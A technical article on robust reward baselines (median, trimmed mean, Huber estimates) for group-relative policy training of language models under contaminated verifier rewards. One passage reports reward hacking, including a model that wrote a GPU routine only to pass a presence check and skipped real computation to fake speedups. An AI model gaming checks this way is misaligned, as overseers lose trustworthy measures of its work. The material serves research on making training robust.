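# Robust Baselines for Group-Relative Policy Training with Contaminated Rewards

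## Group-relative advantages and the ways wrong rewards enter them

Group-relative policy training improves a language model by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, answers one prompt several times. Each answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. A scorer grades each rollout, and this grade is its reward. The method differs from other reinforcement learning methods in that it compares each reward with the others in its group. An update to the model's parameters then makes rollouts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

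The best-known method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model. GRPO spread with the later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes training of this type as the basis of most open reasoning models.

The method assumes that rewards are correct, but every kind of scorer makes mistakes, whether it is a program that compares final answers, a suite of unit tests, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model trained on human or machine labels. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledged that existing algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward signal, even though about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps, were incorrect. It named noise-robust algorithms as future work. One candidate, which is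 easy to try and takes little compute, is to replace the group's average with a statistic that a few wrong values cannot move far, such as a median or a trimmed mean. Whether that helps depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates and on what kinds of wrong rewards occur.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to raise the expected reward J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), where the sum runs over all possible answers. A unit test has no useful derivative, but none is necessary, because only π depends on θ. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

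∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ].

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy produces, so we can estimate it from a few samples. The vector ∇log π(y|x), called the score of answer y, points in the direction that makes y more likely, and the reward determines how far to step in that direction.

The estimate is very noisy when it uses raw rewards. If all rewards are positive, every sampled answer is pushed upward, including the worst one, and the larger pushes outweigh the smaller ones only over many samples. The remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from each reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided b does not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. The average of b ∇log π(y|x) is b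 Σ ∇π(y|x), which is b times the gradient of the total probability, and this is zero because the total probability is always 1. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the baseline lowers variance without adding bias.

A toy case shows how much a baseline can reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, the policy picks each half the time, and θ is the log-odds of the right one. The score is then +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a right answer contributes 0.5 to the estimate and a wrong answer contributes nothing, so the average is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a right answer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong one contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so the estimate no longer varies between samples.

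The ideal baseline is close to the expected reward on the prompt. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict this value. GRPO drops that network and estimates the value from the group's rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, this saves the memory that another set of model weights would take up.

### GRPO and two variants

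For rewards r_1, …, r_G in one group, GRPO computes

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

A_i is the advantage of rollout i. Its sign determines whether the update reinforces or suppresses the rollout, and every token in the rollout receives the same value. The divisor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are now usual. GRPO then uses the advantages in a clipped objective taken from PPO, which limits how far one update can move the policy.

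Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu and colleagues proposed, keeps the centring and drops the divisor:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

(It also removes a length normalisation that reduced the per-token penalty on long wrong answers.) They object to the divisor because it depends on the prompt. A group in which nearly every rollout passes, or nearly every one fails, has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives that prompt extra weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a very small divisor can make gradients unstable. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the bias more strongly, saying that the formula "shouts loudest" about prompts that are almost decided, such as one whose group splits 7 to 1.

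That is true of the single odd rollout but not of the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass/fail rewards the GRPO update on a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average score of the passing rollouts and that of the failing ones. With k passes among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0.5 for a 4–4 split. If the score differences are equally long, the lopsided group therefore still moves the policy less. Without the divisor, the update scales with the square of the standard deviation, 0.11 against 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation thus raises the lopsided group's update from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

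The other variant concerns the condition on b. The group mean contains r_i itself, so strictly speaking the baseline for rollout i does depend on rollout i. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training, averages only the other rollouts:

A_i = r_i − b_i, where b_i = (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1).

Leaving a rollout's own reward out of the group mean only rescales its advantage. If b_i is the mean of the other rewards in a group of size G, then r_i − mean = ((G − 1)/G)(r_i − b_i). In a group of eight, Dr. GRPO's advantage is therefore seven eighths of RLOO's for every rollout, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. This factor matters only when group sizes vary, as in the multi-turn training in *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where some rollouts end early and later groups shrink. No such simple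 relation holds between a median that includes the rollout's own reward and one that leaves it out.

### Two example groups

Example A is a group of eight graded rewards from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. The mean and median are both 0.45, and the population standard deviation (with G in the denominator) is 0.229. If the scorer mistakenly records 8.0 instead of 0.8 for the best rollout, the mean rises to 1.35 and the standard deviation to 2.52.

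| True reward | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage, all rewards correct | −1.53 | −1.09 | −0.65 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| GRPO advantage, last reward recorded as 8.0 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.26 | 2.64 |

The baseline has moved above all seven correctly scored rollouts, so training now suppresses the ones worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which it should reinforce. The differences in advantage among the seven have also shrunk by a factor of eleven, from 0.44 per step to 0.04. These differences are the group's contrast, the information about which of the correctly scored rollouts are better. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case. As one reward grows without limit, its advantage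 approaches √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for G = 8, while every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1), or −0.38, and the contrast vanishes. The divisor therefore caps the mis-scored rollout's advantage but makes the other rollouts nearly indistinguishable.

A reward ten times too large is plausible. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues train a model to write GPU programs and reward it for measured speedup over a reference. They cap the speedup term at 3 because rare timing artefacts would otherwise produce enormous rewards.

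Example B is a group of eight pass/fail rewards with a single 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. GRPO gives the one pass an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. Dr. GRPO gives 0.875 and −0.125, and RLOO gives 1 and −0.143. The GRPO values are the limits that the advantages in Example A were approaching, because one outlier had nearly turned a finely graded group into a group with one pass and seven failures.

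The lone 1 may be a genuine success on a hard prompt, in which case it is the most valuable reward in the batch, or it may equally be a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier marked correct. The central difficulty with robust baselines for pass/fail rewards is that the reward is 1 in both cases. Robust statistics identify bad values by their distance from the others, so they can detect an 8.0 among rewards below 1 but can't distinguish a false 1 from a true one.

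The two verifier errors do different kinds of damage to a group with a single pass. A group whose rewards are all equal has zero advantage everywhere and contributes no update. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured solve rates. If the group's only correct answer is scored as wrong (a false negative), the group contributes no update and the policy loses a chance to learn. If its only pass is a wrong answer scored as correct (a false positive), the error creates the entire update when there should have been none. On a prompt that the policy never solves, a false-positive rate of 5% produces updates from about a third of groups of eight, and all of those updates reinforce wrong answers.

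### Kinds of contamination

Rewards are contaminated when wrong values replace some of the true ones. In Huber's mixture, the classical model in robust statistics, each reward comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − e and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability e, so its overall distribution is (1 − e)P + eQ. *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2023) extends this model to rewards that arrive in sequence, where Q can change from one step to the next and even react adversarially to what has happened so far.

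Huber's model corrupts rewards at random, whereas under adversarial replacement an adversary inspects the finished group, picks the k rewards whose alteration does the most harm, and replaces them with any values. Example A is an instance with k = 1, though not the most harmful one, since the inflated reward went to the rollout that was already the best. The breakdown point is based on this worst case and is the smallest fraction of replaced values that can drive an estimator arbitrarily far from its clean value. A pass/fail verifier limits the adversary somewhat because rewards can only be 0 or 1, so the damage depends on how many rewards are wrong and which rollouts receive them.

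With pass/fail rewards, the simplest random error is the independent flip, in which each verdict reverses independently with some probability. The false-positive rate is the probability that a wrong answer receives a 1, and the false-negative rate is the probability that a correct answer receives a 0. Many experiments set the two rates equal, which makes the flips a Huber mixture in which Q is P with passes and fails exchanged.

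Errors can also affect several rollouts at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, study code generation, where each rollout faces several unit tests, and arrange the results in a grid with a row for each rollout and a column for each test. They flip single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire grid. A column flip changes the result of the same test for every rollout in the group. Flipping the entire grid turns each reward r into 1 − r, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage. In Example B, the genuine success would then receive −2.65 and the seven failures +0.38 each. No statistic of the group can reveal this, because the flipped rewards would also be plausible for a correctly graded group.

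In all four patterns, the noise is redrawn each time the same prompt comes up, so the errors tend to average out over training. Many real verifier errors are instead persistent blind spots, which Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model. A weak test suite that accepts a certain wrong program accepts it on every rollout and in every epoch, so training keeps rewarding the same wrong answer. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, describes such errors as tied to the task, lasting, and one-directional, since wrong code gets rewarded and nothing offsets it.

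The last kind of error is one that the policy learns to trigger. Gupta and Joshi use a distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) between random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy earns high reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Liu and colleagues give a clear example in *Dr. Kernel*. The model wrote a GPU routine, which satisfied a check that such a routine be present, but never called it. The program also skipped the real computation whenever it ran in its default training mode, which produced a large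 measured speedup.

Whether a scoring flaw is a blind spot or a hack depends mostly on the policy's behaviour. The policy can leave the flaw unused for a whole run, or it can find the flaw and gradually exploit it more. An error rate measured before training does not show which will happen, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reports that overall error rates predict training outcomes poorly.

### Which scorers make which errors

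Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct, but the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, usually with an unexpected notation, format or language. These errors are systematic, since "1/2" fails against "0.5" every time, but the policy can exploit them only by learning the format that passes. Persistent false positives also occur, as with one checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

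Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs, because a finite suite leaves gaps. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a much larger suite rejects, although on inspection only about half of those programs are wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker with several tries found, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, a known-incorrect patch that passes the tests. However, repair tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and tended to reject even the reference solution. It is therefore reasonable to assume at first that a suite gives false positives only if humans wrote it.

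Language-model judges also accept responses they should reject, and their false positives are the ones a policy can most easily learn to trigger. On MATH-500, one model verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. Model judges can also accept a response that contains no answer, only a single symbol or a stock opening to a line of reasoning, so a policy needs to happen on only one of these to exploit the judge. False-positive rates on such responses averaged 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

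The errors of learned reward models are harder to summarize. In one calibration, AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so its errors resembled those of a strict answer checker. Process reward models, which grade individual steps of reasoning, reward surface form. Rephrasing the responses of a policy trained against one of them removed 43% of its gain in reward. Reward models also return real numbers, so they can produce outlying values like those in Example A, as timing measurements can but pass/fail scorers cannot.

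### Errors per group

An error rate describes the verifier, but a baseline works on one group at a time, and the question there is how many of the G rewards are wrong. If errors are independent with rate e, the count follows a binomial distribution:

P(k wrong) = C(G, k) e^k (1 − e)^(G − k),

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from G. With G = 8 and e = 10%, the chance of a fully correct group is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%, so 57% of groups hold at least one wrong reward. Only 0.5% hold four or more. Four is the figure to watch, because it is half the group, and at half even the median can fail.

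These figures look better than they should because they assume that errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of answer-checker failures across groups of eight rollouts that found an intraclass correlation of 0.53. A value of 0 would mean that failures within a group are uncorrelated, and 1 would mean that the checker fails on either all of a group's rollouts or none. They caution that shared prompt difficulty may account for part of the correlation. A beta-binomial distribution, which gives each prompt its own error rate, can model the effect of a correlation this large while keeping the average error rate fixed.

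| Average error rate, G = 8 | At least one wrong, independent | Four or more wrong, independent | At least one wrong, correlation 0.53 | Four or more wrong, correlation 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.5% | 23% | 10% |
| 20% | 83% | 5.6% | 42% | 20% |
| 30% | 94% | 19% | 57% | 31% |

At a 10% error rate, correlation between errors more than halves the share of groups with any error and multiplies the share with four or more by nearly twenty. This is a problem for a robust baseline in particular, because it is best suited to groups with one or two wrong rewards, and correlated errors turn many of those into groups with either no errors or too many to correct. The exact percentages depend on the beta-binomial shape, which nobody has fitted to a real verifier here, but the direction of the changes does not.

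Larger groups help only if the reward errors are close to independent. If each reward has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, increasing the group size G from 8 to 16 lowers the chance that at least half the group is wrong from 19% to 7%. If errors instead flip all the rewards in a group together, that chance stays at 30% for any G.

The binomial count also treats false positives and false negatives alike, but the difference is decisive in Example B. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, and the verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 rollouts, 50 pass because they are right and about 48 pass because the verifier erred, so a lone 1 is false almost half the time. At a 1% solve rate, a lone 1 is false about five times in six, and at a 50% solve rate, about one time in twenty. The verifier's passes are therefore reliable on easy prompts but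 close to useless on hard ones, where a single pass receives the largest advantage possible under GRPO.

The formula requires a fixed error rate, which a verifier with a persistent blind spot does not have. If a test suite always accepts one particular wrong program, the number of false rewards in a group is the number of times the policy writes that program. When the policy writes it in 5% of rollouts, about one in 2,700 groups of eight contains four or more false rewards. At 50%, nearly two in three groups do, even though the verifier has not changed.

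## How many wrong rewards each estimator withstands

The number of wrong rewards in a group matters only relative to how many the baseline and the divisor can tolerate. Robust statistics measures this tolerance with the breakdown point, which David Donoho and Peter Huber defined for finite samples in 1983. The breakdown point clearly ranks the mean, the trimmed mean and the median, but it is a poor guide on its own for group-relative training. It concerns only whether an estimate can grow without limit, which neither a normalised advantage nor the mean of pass/fail rewards can do.

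### The breakdown point

For an estimator T and a group r of G rewards, the definition from the previous section reads in symbols:

ε*(T) = min { m/G : sup |T(r′) − T(r)| = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over all groups r′ that differ from r in at most m rewards.

Published figures vary with the convention. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives both this replacement version and one in which the adversary adds bad values to the sample. With added values, the mean breaks at 1/(G + 1) instead of 1/G. Replacement fits GRPO better because the group size is fixed and each wrong reward takes the place of a true one. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, also use replacement but report the largest fraction that an estimator withstands. They therefore give 3/8 for the median of eight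 values, while the definition above gives 4/8.

A single wrong reward can move the mean arbitrarily far, since adding Δ to one of the G rewards in a group shifts the mean by Δ/G. A single wrong reward can also make the standard deviation arbitrarily large.

A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest rewards and averages the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) show in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* why it withstands k wrong values. Replacing k rewards shifts the sorted list by at most k places, so the i-th smallest recorded reward lies between the (i − k)-th and the (i + k)-th smallest true ones. The rewards left after trimming therefore lie within the range of the true rewards. If k + 1 values are enormous, at least one stays in the average, so the breakdown point is (k + 1)/G.

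For an even group size, the median is the average of the two middle rewards, which makes it a trimmed mean with k = G/2 − 1. It breaks once half the rewards are wrong. A leave-one-out median in a group of eight uses seven rewards and also breaks at four wrong ones, so leaving out a rollout's own reward does not reduce robustness by this measure. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that no estimator that shifts along with the data can do better than one half. If four rewards are near 0 and four are near 100, for example, nothing in the group shows which four are true.

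Huber's location estimate breaks only once half the group's rewards are wrong. The estimate is the number m that solves Σ ψ(r_i − m) = 0, where ψ(u) equals u for residuals between −c and c and stays at −c or c beyond them. If m were more than c above every correct reward, each correct reward would contribute −c to the sum and each wrong one at most +c. With a majority of correct rewards, the sum would be negative, so m cannot be that high. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) credits this result to Huber (1984) and adds that estimators whose ψ falls back towards zero for large residuals generally break earlier.

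The threshold c must be fixed in advance or come from a robust measure of spread. If c is a multiple of the group's standard deviation, a single outlier inflates c and pulls the estimate toward itself, so the breakdown point drops to 1/G.

A measure of spread used as a divisor can fail by growing without limit, which shrinks the advantages to zero, or by falling to zero, which makes them infinite. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* covers both cases by applying the definition to the logarithm of the estimate. The MAD withstands growth as well as the median does, but it is zero whenever more than half the rewards tie, because more than half the distances from the median are then zero. If eight rewards are all distinct, it takes four replacements to make the MAD zero. A pass/fail group of eight has a nonzero MAD only when it splits 4–4, which happens in 27% of groups at a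 50% solve rate and less often at any other rate. In every other pass/fail group of eight, the MAD is zero even when no reward is wrong, so it can't be used as the divisor.

The table gives the smallest number of wrong rewards that can break each estimate.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1/G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
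| Trimmed mean, one reward cut from each end | 2/G | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, a quarter of the group cut from each end | 1/4 + 1/G | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Median | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Huber location, fixed threshold | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| MAD, growing without limit | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| MAD, falling to zero | 0 to 1/2, depending on ties | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |

The next table applies the independent and correlated error models from the previous section to these counts, for groups of eight and an average error rate of 10%.

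| Share of groups with enough wrong rewards to break the estimate | Mean | Trimmed, one from each end | Trimmed, two from each end | Median or Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 57% | 19% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Correlation 0.53 | 23% | 16% | 12% | 10% |

Replacing the mean with the median cuts the share of vulnerable groups by a factor of more than 100 when errors are independent and about 2.4 when they are correlated.

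### Why normalised advantages never break down

In a group of G rollouts, GRPO's advantages average zero and their squares add up to G. If one rollout has advantage a, the others must sum to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |a| ≤ √(G − 1). In a group of eight, no reward can push an advantage past 2.65 in absolute value. GRPO's advantages therefore have no breakdown point in the classical sense, because no number of wrong rewards can make them arbitrarily large.

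This gives little protection in Example A. The 8.0 recorded for the best rollout is an extreme error, but a far smaller error would cause much of the same damage.

| Best reward recorded as | Baseline | Its advantage | Contrast kept among the other seven | Correctly scored rollouts with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.45 | 1.53 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.55 | 2.39 | 52% | 1 |
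| 2.4 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 33% | 2 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 2.59 | 24% | 3 |
| 8.0 | 1.35 | 2.64 | 9% | 3 |
| 80 | 10.35 | 2.65 | 0.9% | 3 |

Doubling the reward halves the contrast and makes training suppress one rollout that it should have reinforced. Past 2.8, the baseline is above all seven other rewards, so no more signs can reverse. The outlier's advantage rises only from 2.39 to 2.65, so in a training log that records only the largest advantage, a doubled reward would look almost the same as one a hundred times too large.

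The general formula comes from Li and colleagues. Write s for the group's standard deviation. If reward j grows by Δ, the variance becomes

s² + 2Δ(r_j − mean)/G + (G − 1)Δ²/G².

The advantages of two other rollouts i and k differ by (r_i − r_k) divided by the new standard deviation, so this difference shrinks as Δ grows and the advantages approach the limits given in the previous section.

By the same formula, if a reward starts at the group mean, an error of Δ = s·G·√(3/(G − 1)) halves the contrast. That is 4.0 standard deviations in a group of four, 5.2 in a group of eight and 7.2 in a group of 16. The error a group can tolerate grows only about as fast as √G.

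Li and colleagues measure the contrast between correctly scored rollouts in saved batches as the root mean square difference in advantage over all pairs, and compare its values before and after the error. In an offline test, they altered one reward at a time in 5,000 groups of 16, using scores from a learned reward model. A shift of 4σ left 14.5% of the original contrast, and a shift of 16σ left 3.6%.

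A shift of 4σ in this test is about 28 within-group standard deviations, because σ is the spread of the whole stream of rewards, 1.165, whereas rewards within a typical group had a spread of about 0.165. Putting 28 into the variance formula gives a divisor 6.9 times too large and a retained contrast of 14.5%, which matches the measured value. The test confirms the arithmetic on real rewards, but it does not measure how often a reward model makes errors of that size.

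The exact limits depend on whether the code divides by G or G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, but the contrast disappears either way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide by G − 1 in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and obtain limiting magnitudes of (G − 1)/√G and 1/√G, or 2.47 and 0.35 in a group of eight.

### Contrast and sign as criteria for bounded rewards

Many rewards lie between 0 and 1, so m wrong rewards move the mean by at most m/G, and the mean never breaks down in the classical sense. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* mentions that the definition can be adapted to bounded quantities. One option is to count reaching the edge of the set as breakdown, which Davies and Gather discussed in 2005, according to *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021). This adaptation is not much use for a reward baseline, because the mean of eight rewards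 reaches 1 only if all eight are 1, and the update can be badly wrong long before that.

It is more informative to look at the advantages of the correctly scored rollouts and ask two things about them:

- **Loss of contrast.** How much smaller are the differences among their advantages than they would be if every reward in the group were correct?
- **Reversal of sign.** How many of them have an advantage of the opposite sign to the one they would have if every reward were correct?

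The contrast between two advantages depends only on the divisor, because the baseline cancels out of their difference. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so the sign of each advantage depends only on the baseline. A robust baseline can therefore repair signs in Example A, but not contrast. Dr. GRPO has no divisor, so it always keeps the full contrast, but its baseline can reverse signs just as easily as GRPO's.

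Even when rewards are bounded, one wrong reward can distort both the mean and the standard deviation. Take eight good answers with true rewards from 0.80 to 0.87 in steps of 0.01, and suppose the scorer fails to parse the best one and records 0. The mean falls from 0.835 to 0.726, so all seven correctly scored answers now lie above it, including four that should be below. The standard deviation grows from 0.023 to 0.275, so dividing by it shrinks the differences between those seven answers to 8% of their proper size. The 0 is within the allowed range, but it does about as much harm as the 8.0 in Example A because the harm depends on the size of the error relative to the spread within the group.

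The next table counts reversed signs among the correctly scored rollouts under the mean and the median.

| True rewards in a group of eight | Error | Reversed signs, mean | Reversed signs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | Best recorded as 8.0 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | Worst recorded as 8.0 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | Best recorded as 0 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 0.80 to 0.87 | Best recorded as 0 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

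In the third row, the median does no better than the mean. The rewards already fill most of the interval from 0 to 1, so a bounded error moves both the mean and the median by only 0.1. The median has a clear advantage when the error is large compared with the spread of the correct rewards, either because the reward has no upper limit or because the rollouts are nearly equal in quality.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, m wrong rewards in a group of G shift the mean by at most m/G. A correctly scored rollout therefore keeps the sign of its advantage if its reward is more than m/G from the clean mean. For one wrong reward, this margin is 0.25 in a group of four, 0.125 in a group of eight and 0.0625 in a group of 16. The median's margin is measured in ranks instead of reward units, since m wrong rewards move the median by at most m places in the sorted list.

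An estimator that has not broken down in the classical sense can still give rollouts advantages with the wrong sign. Suppose an adversary records the three worst rewards in Example A as 8.0. Three errors are below the median's breakdown count of four, and the median stays finite, at 0.75. But the rollouts worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 now fall below the baseline, so three of the five correctly scored rollouts have the wrong sign. In this group, each such error reverses one sign, starting with the first. The breakdown point guarantees that no single error can do more than that, however large it is.

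With pass/fail rewards, the mean always lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting it never makes a recorded 1 negative or a recorded 0 positive. Errors on other rollouts can therefore change the size of a correctly scored rollout's advantage but cannot reverse its sign. The advantage is zero when all the recorded rewards agree. Otherwise, a rollout with a false reward always gets an advantage with the wrong sign, as it would with any other baseline strictly between 0 and 1.

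Wrong rewards also do little to reduce contrast, the difference in GRPO advantage between a pass and a failure. In a pass/fail group of eight, contrast is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it ranges from 2.0 for a 4–4 split to 3.02 for a 7–1 split. As long as at least one correctly recorded pass and one correctly recorded failure remain, errors cannot reduce contrast below about two thirds of its clean value. The ordinary mean of pass/fail rewards is therefore already about as robust as a baseline can be on both criteria, and the harm comes from the false rewards themselves.

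### How far off the baseline can be

A different branch of the theory bounds the distance between an estimate and the true expected reward when a fraction e of the sample is wrong. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, study a variant of the trimmed mean. It splits the sample into two halves of N values, reads a low and a high cut-off from the sorted first half, clips the second half at those cut-offs and averages it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

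C σ ( √e + √(log(1/δ)/N) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and C a constant that does not depend on their distribution.

Only the second term, ordinary sampling error, shrinks as the sample grows. No estimator can avoid the first for every distribution with finite variance. For example, a reward might be 0 with probability 1 − e and otherwise +σ/√e or −σ/√e with equal chance. An adversary can set every positive value to 0 using only about half the permitted changes. The altered sample then looks exactly like a clean sample from a distribution whose mean is lower by σ√e/2.

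When one reward in a group of G is wrong, σ√e equals σ/√G, the standard error of the group's mean. Up to constants, a good robust estimator can therefore limit the damage from one arbitrarily wrong reward to the level of noise the baseline already has. This would be useful for groups of eight or 16, but because of the constants, the theorems don't guarantee it at those sizes.

Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator trims a fraction 8e + 12 log(4/δ)/N from each end, where N is half the number of rewards. This fraction must stay below one half, which requires more than 210 rewards even when none are wrong and the allowed failure probability is 5%. In a group of eight, N is 4, and the fraction to trim from each end is more than four times the sample even at δ = 1, which provides no guarantee.

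Oliveira and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for the ordinary trimmed mean, without splitting the sample. They set k to the permitted number of wrong values plus log(4/δ), rounded up. With one wrong reward in eight, k can be at most 3, which makes the trimmed mean the median, so the failure probability δ must be at least 54%. Another condition in the theorem excludes groups of eight altogether.

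This theory offers little even for a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. For uncontaminated data with finite variance, the general bound of Oliveira and colleagues guarantees that the trimmed mean of 64 values is within 5.1σ of the true mean with about 95% probability. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes no more about the distribution, guarantees that the plain mean is within 0.6σ at the same probability. Oliveira and colleagues also prove bounds with sharper constants under stronger assumptions, but they say the constants in those assumptions are too large to be practically meaningful.

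Two papers that use these estimators in Q-learning state the restrictions explicitly. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) requires e to be below 1/16, so its guarantee does not cover even one wrong reward in a group of 16. It also requires a failure probability of at least 4 exp(−M/2) for M rewards, which is 7% at M = 8. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), each reward is wrong with probability e, so the number of errors is random and the minimum failure probability rises to 8 exp(−M/2). This is about 15% at M = 8 and exceeds 100% at M = 4.

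Even the 15% is optimistic, because the cut-offs in the 2026 algorithm impose a much stricter condition. With no errors and a 5% failure probability, the lower cut-off falls below the upper one only when there are more than 1,500 rewards. The bounds are best read as showing how the error scales with e and the sample size, and they give no guarantee for a group of eight.

One result in the 2026 paper carries over to small groups. If the true rewards lie in a known range, Maity and Mitra clip every recorded reward to that range and take the mean. The contamination term is then proportional to e times the width of the range, rather than to σ√e. This needs no minimum group size, because after clipping, each wrong reward can move the mean by at most the width divided by G.

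When a program already keeps rewards between 0 and 1, clipping changes nothing, and the plain mean is the recommended estimator. If rewards can leave their proper range, clipping comes before any choice of baseline. In Example A, clipping the 8.0 to 1.0 lowers the baseline from 1.35 to 0.475. No advantage then has the wrong sign, and the seven correctly scored rollouts keep 84% of their contrast. Clipping at 3.0 helps much less because the baseline is then 0.725, which is still above the rewards of all seven.

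### What robustness costs when the rewards are correct

If all rewards are correct and roughly Gaussian, the mean is the most precise estimate of the expected reward, and more robust estimators are noisier. The usual measure of this loss of precision is efficiency, the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the alternative. The median's efficiency approaches 2/π, or about 64%, as the sample grows.

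The median is somewhat more efficient in small groups. Park and colleagues simulated ten million Gaussian samples of each size and found that its efficiency was 84% for four values, 74% for eight and 69% for 16. The median of eight rewards is thus about as precise as the mean of six. Efficiency is lower for odd sample sizes, because the median is then a single reward rather than the average of two. A leave-one-out median in a group of eight uses seven rewards, so its efficiency is 68%.

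The Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of values, had an efficiency of 94% for eight values and 95% for 16 in the same simulations. It withstands two wrong rewards in a group of eight and four in a group of 16. For graded rewards with occasional isolated errors, it seems a better choice than the median, which withstands one more error in a group of eight but loses a quarter of the efficiency. In a group of four, the version that doesn't pair any reward with itself is identical to the mean and withstands no errors.

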